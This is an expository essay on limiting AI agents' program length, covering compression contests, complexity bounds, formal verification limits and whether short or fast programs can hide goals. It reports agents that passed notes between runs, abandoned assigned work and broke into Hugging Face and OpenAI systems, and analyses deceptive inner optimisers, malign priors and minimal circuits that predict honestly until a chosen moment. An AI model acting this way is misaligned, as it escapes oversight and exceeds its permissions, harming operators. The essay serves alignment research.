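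Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that sometimes tries other actions can discover that the threat is empty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends more exploration, for example by *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. But exploration can be disastrous in a world with real traps. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an exploring agent with a long-run guarantee, must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

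### Counting the decoder

In practice, one can fix the machine before anyone writes a program for it, then count everything the programmer adds. The Hutter Prize (*500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*) rewards people who compress a particular gigabyte of text from Wikipedia. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that decompresses it. If the decompressor's size didn't count, a contestant could put the whole text into it and submit an empty file.

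The Hutter Prize rules count the length of any command-line options toward the total size and forbid the decompressor from receiving outside information. They also limit it to about 50 hours of running time and 10 gigabytes of memory. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original file's size.

Counting the decompressor adds very little to an honest contestant's score. In the 2017 winning entry, which compressed a smaller extract, the compressed text was 15,242,496 bytes and the decompressor was 42,448. Contestants may submit source code in C++ or Python, so the score still depends somewhat on those languages, but nobody designed them around this text and they are available to everyone.

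Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI held in 2026, applied a similar rule to language models. The aim was to train a model to predict unseen web text as accurately as possible. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* explains that each submission, including the model's weights and training code, had to fit into 16 megabytes. Training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions.

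Some valid submissions kept learning during the test. One predicted a stretch of text, adjusted to that stretch after scoring, and then predicted the next, resetting for each new document. The 16-megabyte limit applied to the model at the start of each document, but not to what it had learned by the end.

The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, suggests a form of sequential coding for large neural networks. A trained network's weights may take up more space than the text being compressed, but the decompressor can start with an untrained network, whose code is short, and train it on the text recovered so far. The FAQ describes such programs as "small-ROM" and "large-RAM" because their fixed code is short and almost everything else is in working memory.

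### How much an agent can take in

How complex can an agent become after it starts? Let s₀ be its starting program, x the sequence of all inputs it receives in the first t cycles, and s_t its state after those cycles. If the agent makes random choices, count the random bits as inputs. A program can then reproduce s_t in three steps:

1. Generate s₀ from its shortest description, which takes K(s₀) bits.
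2. Generate the inputs from their shortest description, which takes K(x) bits.
3. Run s₀ on these inputs for t cycles and print the resulting state. This takes a fixed amount of code and about log₂ t bits to specify t.

Marking where each part ends takes a few more bits. The shortest program for s_t is at most as long as this one, so

K(s_t) ≤ K(s₀) + K(x) + a term of order log t.

This is a case of a general rule that applying a function f to any object x raises the object's complexity by at most the complexity of f, plus a constant. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) writes the rule as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

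Suppose an agent with a 10,000-bit program receives 1,000 unpredictable bits from a camera every second. After a year, it has received about 31.5 billion bits, and the starting program accounts for about one part in three million of the bound. Cutting the program from 10,000 bits to 1,000 would lower the bound by 9,000 bits, the amount the camera supplies in nine seconds.

An agent that ignores the camera uses very little of this room, because its state stays simple. But a program of a few lines that records everything comes close to the bound. This quantifies Orseau and Ring's remark that the environment determines the agent's length after the first step.

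The bound grows more slowly if the environment is simple. Suppose that a deterministic program q of 500 bits generates all the inputs, including its reactions to the agent's actions. One can then reproduce the agent's state by simulating the agent and q together, so

K(s_t) ≤ K(s₀) + K(q) + a term of order log t.

The 10,000-bit agent's state would then have a description of little more than 10,500 bits, however long the agent ran. No such limit applies if the environment keeps producing random events.

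In an extreme case, the starting program is an interpreter that waits for a message and runs it as a program. This agent can become any other agent if someone sends it the right message. A length limit that leaves room for the interpreter therefore rules out no later behaviour. It only requires the necessary information to arrive after the start.

Strictly speaking, the interpreter's policy never changes. The starting program computes the whole policy, so its description stays within l bits. But the rule the agent follows after a particular past can need a longer description. "Run the first program that arrives" is a short rule, but after a billion-bit program has arrived, describing what the agent will do from then on may take a billion bits.

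Files, tools and other programs can supply information in the same way. Sunehag points out that one has to decide what counts as part of the system before measuring it, and that a file can be counted either way. The file's contents are part of s_t if it belongs to the agent, and otherwise become inputs when the agent reads them. Either way, material added later doesn't count towards the length of the starting program.

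Sunehag recounts an example from reports that OpenAI and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published in August 2026. In hundreds of separate runs, AI agents left notes about their discoveries and suggestions for further work in files that later runs could open. Agents that followed these notes dropped their assigned jobs and joined shared projects, which led to break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research systems. Limiting each agent's starting program would not have limited what accumulated in the files.

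### What computation adds

An agent can also gain a great deal by computing, without any input. In the inequality, a billion cycles of computation add only about 30 bits to specify when to stop, plus a small overhead. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, so everything the starting program could eventually work out counts as already in it.

Charles Bennett's concept of *logical depth* measures the computation needed to produce an object from a short program. An object's depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs close to the shortest. A record of coin flips is shallow, because its shortest program contains the record and just prints it. A chess endgame table, which lists whether each position with a few pieces is won, drawn or lost, can be very deep. A short program containing the rules of chess can generate the whole table, but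 only with extensive computation.

The definition requires a program close to the shortest because a longer program could contain the finished table. Sunehag's *work-bounded complexity* instead fixes the amount of work and measures the least extra information a given system needs to reach its goal within that limit.

For example, suppose that a checking program accepts exactly one string of n bits. A search procedure receives the first few bits as a hint and tries all the possible continuations in numerical order. If the correct string consists entirely of ones, it comes last, so a hint of λ bits leaves 2^(n−λ) tests. For a string of 20 bits, this gives:

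| Bits in the hint | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 6 | 16,384 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 |

Each further bit of the hint halves the work, the same trade-off between bits and time as in Levin search. With a budget of 1,000 tests, the work-bounded complexity is 11 bits, since a 10-bit hint leaves 1,024 tests, 24 over the budget.

Given the checking program, "the string it accepts" is a complete description of the answer. This description is just as short for a 200-bit string, although a full search would then take about 10^60 tests. The numbers in the table apply only to this search, and Sunehag notes that another method may be faster.

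Once the agent has found the 20-bit string, it can store it. This barely changes the Kolmogorov complexity of its state, because the agent could have worked out the string anyway. But it saves the agent about a million tests the next time it needs the string. Sunehag calls such stored information *work-reducing information*.

Such information can be very compact. In another of Sunehag's examples, each cell in a row contains 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes to 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and to 1 if it doesn't. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulating the row takes 524,800 updates. But because 1,024 is a power of two, almost all the contributions cancel out, and the result depends only on the starting values of the cell itself and the cell 1,024 places to its right. An agent that discovers this shortcut needs only a few extra lines of code to use it, so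 even a tight limit on its later size might not prevent the improvement.

Self-play can produce knowledge that takes up much more space. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out that the rules and the learning algorithm are simple to describe, but the trained networks are large and play at a superhuman level. A short program could reproduce the networks by repeating the training with the same random seeds, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. But the program would have to redo all the computation, while a player who has the networks can use them immediately.

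Finzi, Qiu and colleagues measure what an observer with limited time can learn by combining minimum description length with a time limit. They choose, from the programs that can calculate the probability of the data within T steps, the one that gives the shortest total description on average. The length of that program is the data's *epiplexity*, and the bits needed to encode the data with it count as randomness.

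By this measure, the output of a good pseudorandom generator contains almost no structure for an observer with limited time, even though a short program produces it. Conway's Game of Life also has very short rules, and an observer with unlimited time could simulate them. An observer who can't do that may have to learn which objects appear on the grid and how they move. The best program for this observer can therefore be longer than the program that generated the data.

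Finzi, Qiu and colleagues prove only that, if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. Logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data, so the theorem does not establish that self-play creates as much structure as the size of AlphaZero's networks might suggest.

### A genome and a puzzle solver

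The human genome is a natural example of a short starting program that leads to something much larger. It has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compared this with the space needed to list the connections in a brain. Suppose there are 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes 37 bits. The list would take up 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

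The genome therefore cannot list an arbitrary set of connections. It has to encode rules for growing a brain, and experience and random events during development add detail. Zador nevertheless argued that most animal behaviour is innate and that learning explains less of it than many AI researchers assume. In his view, evolution has compressed the necessary wiring into those rules through what he called a "genomic bottleneck".

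Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in 2024. As the genome, they used a small network that calculated the strength of each connection in a larger network from the labels of the two neurons it joined. This compressed some standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the larger network's performance before any training of its own could approach that of a fully trained one. A short starting program can thus contain considerable skill as well as the ability to learn.

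The genome's length also leaves out part of the decoder. DNA needs a cell to read it, and the first cell already contains the molecular machinery to do so.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, an artificial system that learns almost everything after it sees its task. It solves visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

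For each puzzle, CompressARC starts with a new, randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters and trains it for about 20 minutes to describe the known grids in as few bits as possible. The network also fills in the missing grid, on the principle that the shortest description of the known grids is likely to contain the right answer.

CompressARC solved 20 percent of the puzzles in the public evaluation set and 34.75 percent of those in the training set. A standard image-processing network that also learned only from the puzzle it was solving solved 0.75 percent of the evaluation puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 ARC competition, calls the generalisation of such a compact network remarkable.

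CompressARC scores lower than systems that use more information or a different kind of search. Liao and Gu cite a brute-force search through possible rules that scored 40 percent on a private set of puzzles without training, and a system based on a large language model that scored 87.5 percent in 2024. Later language models have passed 90 percent.

The experiment shows how much a program can learn from one puzzle's data, but CompressARC did not start from nothing. Stored at 32 bits each, its 76,000 parameters take up about 2.4 million bits, although a short program can generate their random starting values. The network's design is the more important part of the starting program. Liao and Gu built it by hand to treat a puzzle the same way when it is rotated or flipped, or when its colours are swapped. They also used the training puzzles to improve the design.

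Liao and Gu put this effort into the network's design because a single program that prints all the puzzles needs to contain the design only once, but needs a separate code for each puzzle. A more elaborate design is therefore worthwhile if it shortens those codes, in total, by more than its own extra length. In effect, Liao and Gu designed a language in which typical ARC puzzles have short descriptions.

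### Limiting the whole state at all times

A designer can also limit everything the agent carries at any time. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) treats a *bounded agent* as a finite automaton that may choose its actions at random. The automaton's state includes everything about the agent, such as its parameters, memory and update rules.

On a fixed machine, a state of at most b bits has a description of at most b bits plus a small overhead, whatever the agent has observed. If the agent with the camera had a limit of one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, its memory would be full after about three months. It would then have to discard something to store more unpredictable data.

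Abel and colleagues measure an agent's size at a given time by the smallest number of states that can reproduce its behaviour from then on. They prove that this number never increases and never exceeds the number of states the agent has. For example, suppose an agent presses lever A 1,000 times and then lever B forever, while its observations stay the same. Reproducing its remaining behaviour takes 1,001 states at the beginning, 501 after 500 presses, and one after 1,000 presses.

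This is consistent with the growth inequality because the two results measure different things. The number of states at the beginning has to cover every course the agent's learning could take. Experience rules out some of these courses, even if the agent's current state is harder to describe than its starting state.

A limit on the whole state does restrict behaviour, but the restriction can be very weak. An agent with 100 bits of state has about 10^30 possible states. If its observations never change and its choices are deterministic, it must start repeating itself within that many cycles. At a billion cycles per second, the repetition might not start for 40 trillion years.

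In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on an agent's state from its place in its environment. Like Orseau and Ring, they consider an agent computed by its environment, and they give the Game of Life as an example. The agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so it has finitely many internal states and can't produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

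The *big world hypothesis* is the idea that the world is bigger than any agent in it. An agent that is too small to store the best solution for the whole world may do better if it keeps adapting a partial solution to its current circumstances. Its behaviour can therefore keep changing even when its total size is limited.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent whose goal is what they call *interactivity* is suboptimal if it stops learning. Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex in itself but easy to predict from its past. For learning agents, they use a version that measures how much continued learning reduces prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning automatically scores zero. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as winning at Nim, has to keep learning.

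A limit on the total state also has to cover any external storage. In 1962, Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with only seven internal states, which can run any program because it has an unlimited tape. If an agent can write to files that the limit does not count, those files can serve as its tape.

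## Whether a short program is easier to check

Minsky's machine has fewer than 30 instructions, but it can run any program, so reading those instructions does not tell an inspector what it will do. A small agent is therefore not necessarily easy to check. An inspector might read the agent's program, test it on every input or prove that it is safe. A length limit makes the program easier to read, but for testing and proof, the amount of memory the agent has often matters more than the length of its program.

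### Rice's theorem

No method can determine, for every agent's program, whether the agent could ever open a certain valve. An inspector with such a method could also determine whether any program h eventually halts, by writing an agent that runs h in the background, one step per cycle, and opens the valve if and only if h halts, and then applying the method to that agent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts.

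Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. *Rice's theorem* states that no method can determine, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every computable function has the property or none does. The theorem is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a program's length or to whether the program contains a particular instruction. An inspector can also run an agent on given observations to see what it does in its first thousand cycles, provided that it always answers in time. But a time limit on each action does not solve the problem of the valve, since the agent that runs h needs very little time per cycle.

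A limit of l bits leaves finitely many programs, so a finite table can correctly list whether each one can ever open the valve. For l = 20, the table has about two million entries. Instead of the whole table, a checker can use a single number, as with Legg's predictor. Here it is the number of programs that can ever open the valve. The checker runs all the programs in parallel on all possible observations, and once that many have opened the valve, the others never will.

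No single method can find this number for every l, because such a method would solve the halting problem. A correct checker also can't be much shorter than the programs it checks. If a checker C determines which programs of at most l bits halt, another program can use C to run only those and then print the first string that none of them prints. This string has a complexity greater than l, so the program that prints it must be longer than l bits. That program contains only C, the number l and some fixed code, so C must be at least l bits long, minus the bits needed for the number l and the fixed code.

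### How much a tiny machine can do

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, shows how hard it is to complete such a table even for very small programs. A Turing machine with n states starts on an endless tape of zeros. At each step it reads a 0 or a 1, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and enters its next state. S(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take before halting. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine ever halts by running it for that many steps. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, so none can compute S(n) for every n.

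A five-state machine has ten instructions with 21 options each, so specifying one takes about 44 bits. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no five-state machine halts later came only in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains this proof, which the proof assistant Coq checks. There are 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but removing duplicates and ignoring instructions that are never used leaves 181,385,789 to check. General methods settled all but 13 of these, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 runs for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. The proof that another never halts is almost 7,000 lines long.

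With six states, or about 56 bits, the problem is still open. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* gives the best lower bound, from June 2025, as more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. Here 10↑↑k is a tower of k tens, each the exponent of the one below, and the expression is read from right to left. Even 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. On 30 October 2026, 1,303 machines remained undecided.

Antihydra, a difficult six-state machine, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts only if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Blanchard and colleagues report an estimate that the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it can't happen. The estimate assumes that odd and even numbers come up at random. An inspector could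 not safely make that assumption about a program that someone might have designed to misbehave.

Slightly longer programs can encode famous mathematical questions. A machine with 25 states, or about 330 bits, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Another, with 748 states, or just over two kilobytes, halts only if Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it can't prove that this machine runs forever.

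For Peano arithmetic, a weaker system for reasoning about whole numbers, the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a similar machine with 372 states, or less than one kilobyte. An agent that opened the valve only when this machine halted would never open it, but Peano arithmetic could not prove this. So even a very tight length limit doesn't guarantee that a proof of safety exists in a given system.

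### Chaitin's theorem and powerful predictors

Those machines are special constructions, but Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the 1970s, concerns almost all strings. For any consistent formal system that can reason about programs, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

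The proof uses a program that goes through all the proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some string has complexity greater than L, then prints that string. Suppose the rules of the system and the search code take 5,000 bits, and L is 6,000. Writing down L adds fewer than 50 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 5,050 bits would print a string that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can print. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof.

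The same argument works for policies. One can prove that a policy has a program of at most l bits by presenting such a program. But if l is greater than L, the system can't prove that a particular policy needs more than l bits. So if a designer has shortened an agent's program but it is still well above L bits, they can't prove that no shorter program computes the same policy.

Legg applies the argument to predictors. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n bits long. A program that searches all proofs in a formal system for one that some predictor p has this ability needs only fixed code and a term of order log n to specify n. If the search succeeded, it would give a description of p much shorter than n bits. Beyond some value of n, the system therefore can't prove that any predictor is this powerful, although such predictors exist. Legg puts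 the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine.

Adding axioms can raise the threshold, but only by about as many bits as the axioms take to write down. Legg concludes that extremely powerful learning agents cannot be discovered mathematically. This conclusion depends on a very demanding standard of power, which includes learning sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Legg also gives a short predictor, with a proof, for sequences that programs can generate in a reasonable time. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs of more limited properties either, such as never opening a valve.

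### When memory is limited

Despite these results, a designer can still choose a program that is easy to check, for example by limiting the agent's total memory. An agent with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, and an inspector can in principle go through them all. This is the basis of *model checking*. The checker begins at the agent's starting state, follows every possible observation to the next state, marks each state it reaches, and continues until it finds a forbidden action or runs out of new states.

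The table assumes a billion states per second, one possible observation in each state, and one bit of storage to mark each state:

| Agent's memory | States | Time to check | Storage for the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^6 | 1 millisecond | 131 kilobytes |
| 40 bits | about 10^12 | 18 minutes | 137 gigabytes |
| 60 bits | about 10^18 | 37 years | 144 petabytes |
| 80 bits | about 10^24 | 38 million years | 151 billion terabytes |

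If there are 1,000 possible observations in each state, the check takes 1,000 times as long. An inspector who wants to rule out observations that can't occur has to model the environment too, and each bit of the environment's state doubles the number of combinations. Model checkers can often handle much larger systems by grouping similar states, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

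Program length hardly affects this calculation. The agent with a million coin flips written into its table has a very long program, but it carries over only 20 bits, so a computer can check all its situations in about a millisecond. The agent that learns its table is much harder to check exhaustively, because its program of a few lines has about 2^1,000,000 possible states.

### Proofs about particular networks

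A designer can also require each program to come with a proof, as AIXItl does with its candidates. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how long such proofs need to be for small neural networks. They trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all. They compared this with shorter calculations on the network's weights that also guarantee a minimum accuracy:

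| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simpler inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use approximations and worst-case assumptions | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs depend on knowing how the networks work. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and copies the number with the most weight to its output. An input with four different numbers behaves like a mixture of simpler inputs, so if the network is right on all of those, it is right on the mixture. This saves more work as the task grows. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10^18 inputs to run, but the proof based on simpler inputs would take only about six times as long as it does with four, according to the formula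 for its running time.

All 151 networks are the same size, but the same method gave better guarantees for some than for others. In several of the shortest proofs, the guarantee was tighter when the network's weights fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general test of explanations, since a good explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight guarantee.

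The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of a network separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small across the layers of a network. If so, the method may not work for large networks. Even a guarantee of 95.3 percent leaves almost 800,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, so it can't rule out rare triggers.

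### Proofs about ordinary software

For ordinary software, length is also a poor guide to how much work a proof takes. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code. For CompCert, a verified compiler, the ratio is 8 to 1, according to Dafny (2025). The five-state machine with the 7,000-line proof has only ten instructions, so its proof runs to about 700 lines per instruction.

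One likely reason is that programmers write software so that they can explain why it works, and a proof can follow that explanation. Nobody designed the five-state machine to be understood. A search for the shortest program that does a job may likewise find one that works for no obvious reason, so minimising length could make a program harder to check.

AI has greatly reduced the human effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all permitted inputs under 64 megabytes, which is more than anyone could test one by one. But the proofs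 show only that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

A checking program verifies the proofs, so nobody has to read them. For example, a reader who trusts Coq needs to read only 121 lines to know what the five-state proof establishes. For a person, the length of the statement being proved may therefore matter more than the length of the program. "Never opens the valve while the pressure is high" is short, but nobody has a comparably short and precise statement of "acts in people's interests".

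A designer can also keep only the critical part of an agent small. Suppose a large program that nobody understands controls a plant, and a ten-line filter blocks any command to open the valve while the pressure is high. A proof about the filter shows that no such command gets through, whatever the large program computes. The proof assumes that the pressure reading is correct and that the large program can't alter or bypass the filter.

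### What becomes checkable under each limit

| What the designer limits or requires | What an inspector can establish | What may remain out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Program length only | The length, and anything the program does within a fixed number of steps | Whether the agent ever takes a given action |
| Program length and time per action | The action after any given history | Whether any history leads to a given action |
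| Total memory | Whether any history leads to a given action, by going through all the states | The same question in practice, if there are too many states |
| A proof for each program | The property in the proof | Any property that nobody has stated or proved |

These guarantees hold only if the inspector's assumptions are correct. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a report on 105 million test runs of a program with machine-checked proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two other bugs. One let an attacker put the program out of service, and none of the stated properties ruled this out. The other was in the supporting software that runs the program, and the proofs had assumed that this software was correct.

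The proofs for the 123 libraries similarly assume a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. For an agent, a proof must also make assumptions about its files, its tools and the messages it receives, because even a check of all its states is incomplete if it can write to an outside file.

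## Whether short or fast programs are free of hidden goals

Nobody can prove that a program acts in people's interests without a precise statement of what that means. A designer might still be able to keep hidden goals out through the choice of program. If every program with aims of its own were longer, or slower, than an honest program for the same job, the designer could simply pick the shortest or the fastest. In *Open question*, Christiano was fairly convinced that picking the shortest program fails, but suspected that picking the fastest works.

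### Short programs that contain whole worlds

Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that short programs can have hidden goals, and Xu (2020) developed the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose someone uses the Solomonoff prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the keyboard. The second program takes vastly more computation but may be shorter, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions than a room. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output the keystrokes.

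Xu compares such detours to an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Writing a 1,000-letter program directly takes 10,000 characters. But the exec command runs any quoted text as ordinary Python. Typing exec takes 40 characters, so the detour takes only a little over 1,000 in total. If the imaginary version had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all of the shortest programs would bypass it.

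The argument needs four premises:

1. Some very short programs compute worlds in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want to influence decisions in other worlds, and realise that people there may rely on the Solomonoff prior.
3. They can work out what such a decision-maker observes, and make their own world's output match it.
4. The program that computes their world is about as short as the honest explanation of the same observations, or shorter.

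If all four are true, the beings can predict correctly for years and then, at an important moment, output whatever serves their aims.

Xu estimates that a suitable world might take about 16 bytes, with a full range of 10 to 1,000. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take 6 bytes in one programming language (and up to 96 in others), an 8-by-8 starting pattern takes 8, and an instruction to read a certain cell at regular intervals takes about 2. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate because nobody has shown that any 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life, though ten live cells can produce a pattern that grows forever.

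The beings' motives are also uncertain. Simulating other worlds uses computing power they could use at home, and the efforts of civilisations with different aims might cancel out. Xu replies that one such effort could bring benefits in many worlds, and that 100 equally influential civilisations could each act with a probability of 1 percent. Even then, two or more would act about a quarter of the time. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suspects that caring about worlds one can influence only in this way is a philosophical mistake.

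Matching the observations may be harder still. The writer nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that beings in a computable world can't run the uncomputable Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who does. They can only simulate people who use a computable substitute, and a practical substitute has to favour programs that answer quickly. Such a substitute would give little weight to a program that computes a whole universe before its first useful prediction.

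A commenter replied that influence does not require an exact simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without simulating the whole government. The commenter conceded that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time would be safe, because no program inside it could predict better. Real predictors usually don't use their computing time that well.

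The beings may have no evidence of which part of their world the program reads, so they also have to guess that. Xu expects them to try the simplest places to describe, such as cells near the starting pattern. Those cells will have changed many times before any life evolves, but a short program could still specify a late time to start reading, because some very large numbers have short descriptions.

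To compare the lengths, the researcher Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, assumes that both worlds have the same laws of physics:

honest program = laws of physics + our starting conditions + location of the predictor

rival program = laws of physics + the other world's starting conditions + location of the simulation.

The rival program needs no code for the beings' technology or plans, because these develop as their world runs. It may also need fewer bits to specify the location. The honest program has to pick out one sensor from all the places in the universe, including the insides of stars. The beings would simulate only places where someone makes decisions, so their choice already narrows down the location.

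Xu guesses that the beings could ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Concentrating on the rest would multiply their weight there by 10^9 to 10^12, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. This is large, but nobody knows the other lengths accurately enough to tell whether it is decisive.

A program can predict well and then turn malign without containing a harmful instruction. The rival program does this by computing a world whose inhabitants decide when to stop predicting honestly. The common objection that a program which turns malign must be longer than one which simply predicts well applies instead to a program with a rare trigger, which needs extra code for its harmful instruction.

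Wyeth used to reject the argument and now accepts part of it. Solomonoff's method does not take into account that a computer inside the universe has to run it. It therefore treats a robot's camera as an unlikely source of data, and this makes a hypothesis in which someone chose that source look better than it should. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead places the agent's policy inside the universes under consideration, and proves that a Solomonoff prior over them never separates into independent beliefs about the agent and its environment.)

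Evidence can weaken the rival hypothesis. Every important moment that passes without interference counts against it, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. But this may take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

The problem may not be specific to this prior. A review posted with Xu's article argues that any sufficiently powerful AI is at risk if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) imagines an honest oracle that must predict whether a president will be glad to have gone to war. If the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, its answer may depend on what it expects the simulators to do.

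A length limit would not exclude such worlds, because at 10 to 1,000 bytes they would fit under almost any limit that leaves room for a good predictor. A limit on running time is more effective. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader proposed considering only programs of at most N bits that finish within T steps, and noted that the usual bound on prediction errors still holds for this restricted class.

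Another reader answered that an inner optimiser can also satisfy the bound. Hutter's bound limits the total squared error but not when the errors happen. A program could therefore predict almost perfectly for years and make its few errors when they would advance its goals.

### Can the smallest circuit have aims of its own?

A *Boolean circuit* is a loop-free network of logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. In a circuit of 1,000 gates with a few dozen inputs, describing each gate takes about 20 bits to identify its two sources and 4 bits to identify which of the 16 possible operations it performs. The whole description is about 24,000 bits long, and a computer can evaluate the circuit in about 1,000 steps. Limiting the number of gates therefore limits both description length and running time.

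A short program may still need an enormous circuit, because a loop that runs a billion times becomes a billion copies of the loop's body. A small circuit can't fit a simulation of a universe, so the argument about other worlds doesn't apply to it directly.

Christiano's intuition is that a smaller circuit could skip deliberating about whether to predict well. This assumes that the useful part of the computation can be separated from the goal-directed part. The two might be tangled, or even deliberately encrypted, in which case no efficient method could extract the useful part. That would not refute Christiano's claim, which requires only that a smaller circuit exist, but it would make the claim harder to prove, since the natural proof would show how to build the circuit.

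It also assumes that pursuing another goal takes extra computation, but Wei Dai pointed out that it can save computation. Evolution produced people who like tasty food and make friends rather than people who calculate how to leave the most descendants. Liking food and friends used to have much the same effect and takes far less computation. The smallest circuit for a task might similarly pursue a subgoal, and keep pursuing it in situations where it no longer helps with the task.

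Christiano agreed, but distinguished two cases. An *upstream daemon* aims at something that leads to good performance in training, much as a taste for food once led to having descendants. A *downstream daemon* performs well because doing so serves another aim, such as its own survival. The intuition about skipping the deliberation applies only to downstream daemons. Christiano thought upstream daemons were more likely but easier to handle, because testing in a wider range of situations may expose them. A downstream daemon has a reason to wait for an opportunity that no test will reveal.

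Some tasks require a circuit to simulate an agent. For example, if a circuit must output every step of whatever program its input describes, then an input describing a scheming person forces the circuit to simulate that person. Christiano accepted that a theorem would have to exclude such tasks somehow.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, then offered a counterexample based on circuits that learn:

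1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying images on the basis of a few labelled examples. Assume that the smallest circuit with a given average performance on them first searches for a suitable program and then runs it.
2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive program.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task with a random starting state, which determines which of the original tasks the circuit faces.
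4. Good performance on the combined task is the same as good average performance on the set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest one for the combined task, and it behaves deceptively whenever the problematic case comes up.

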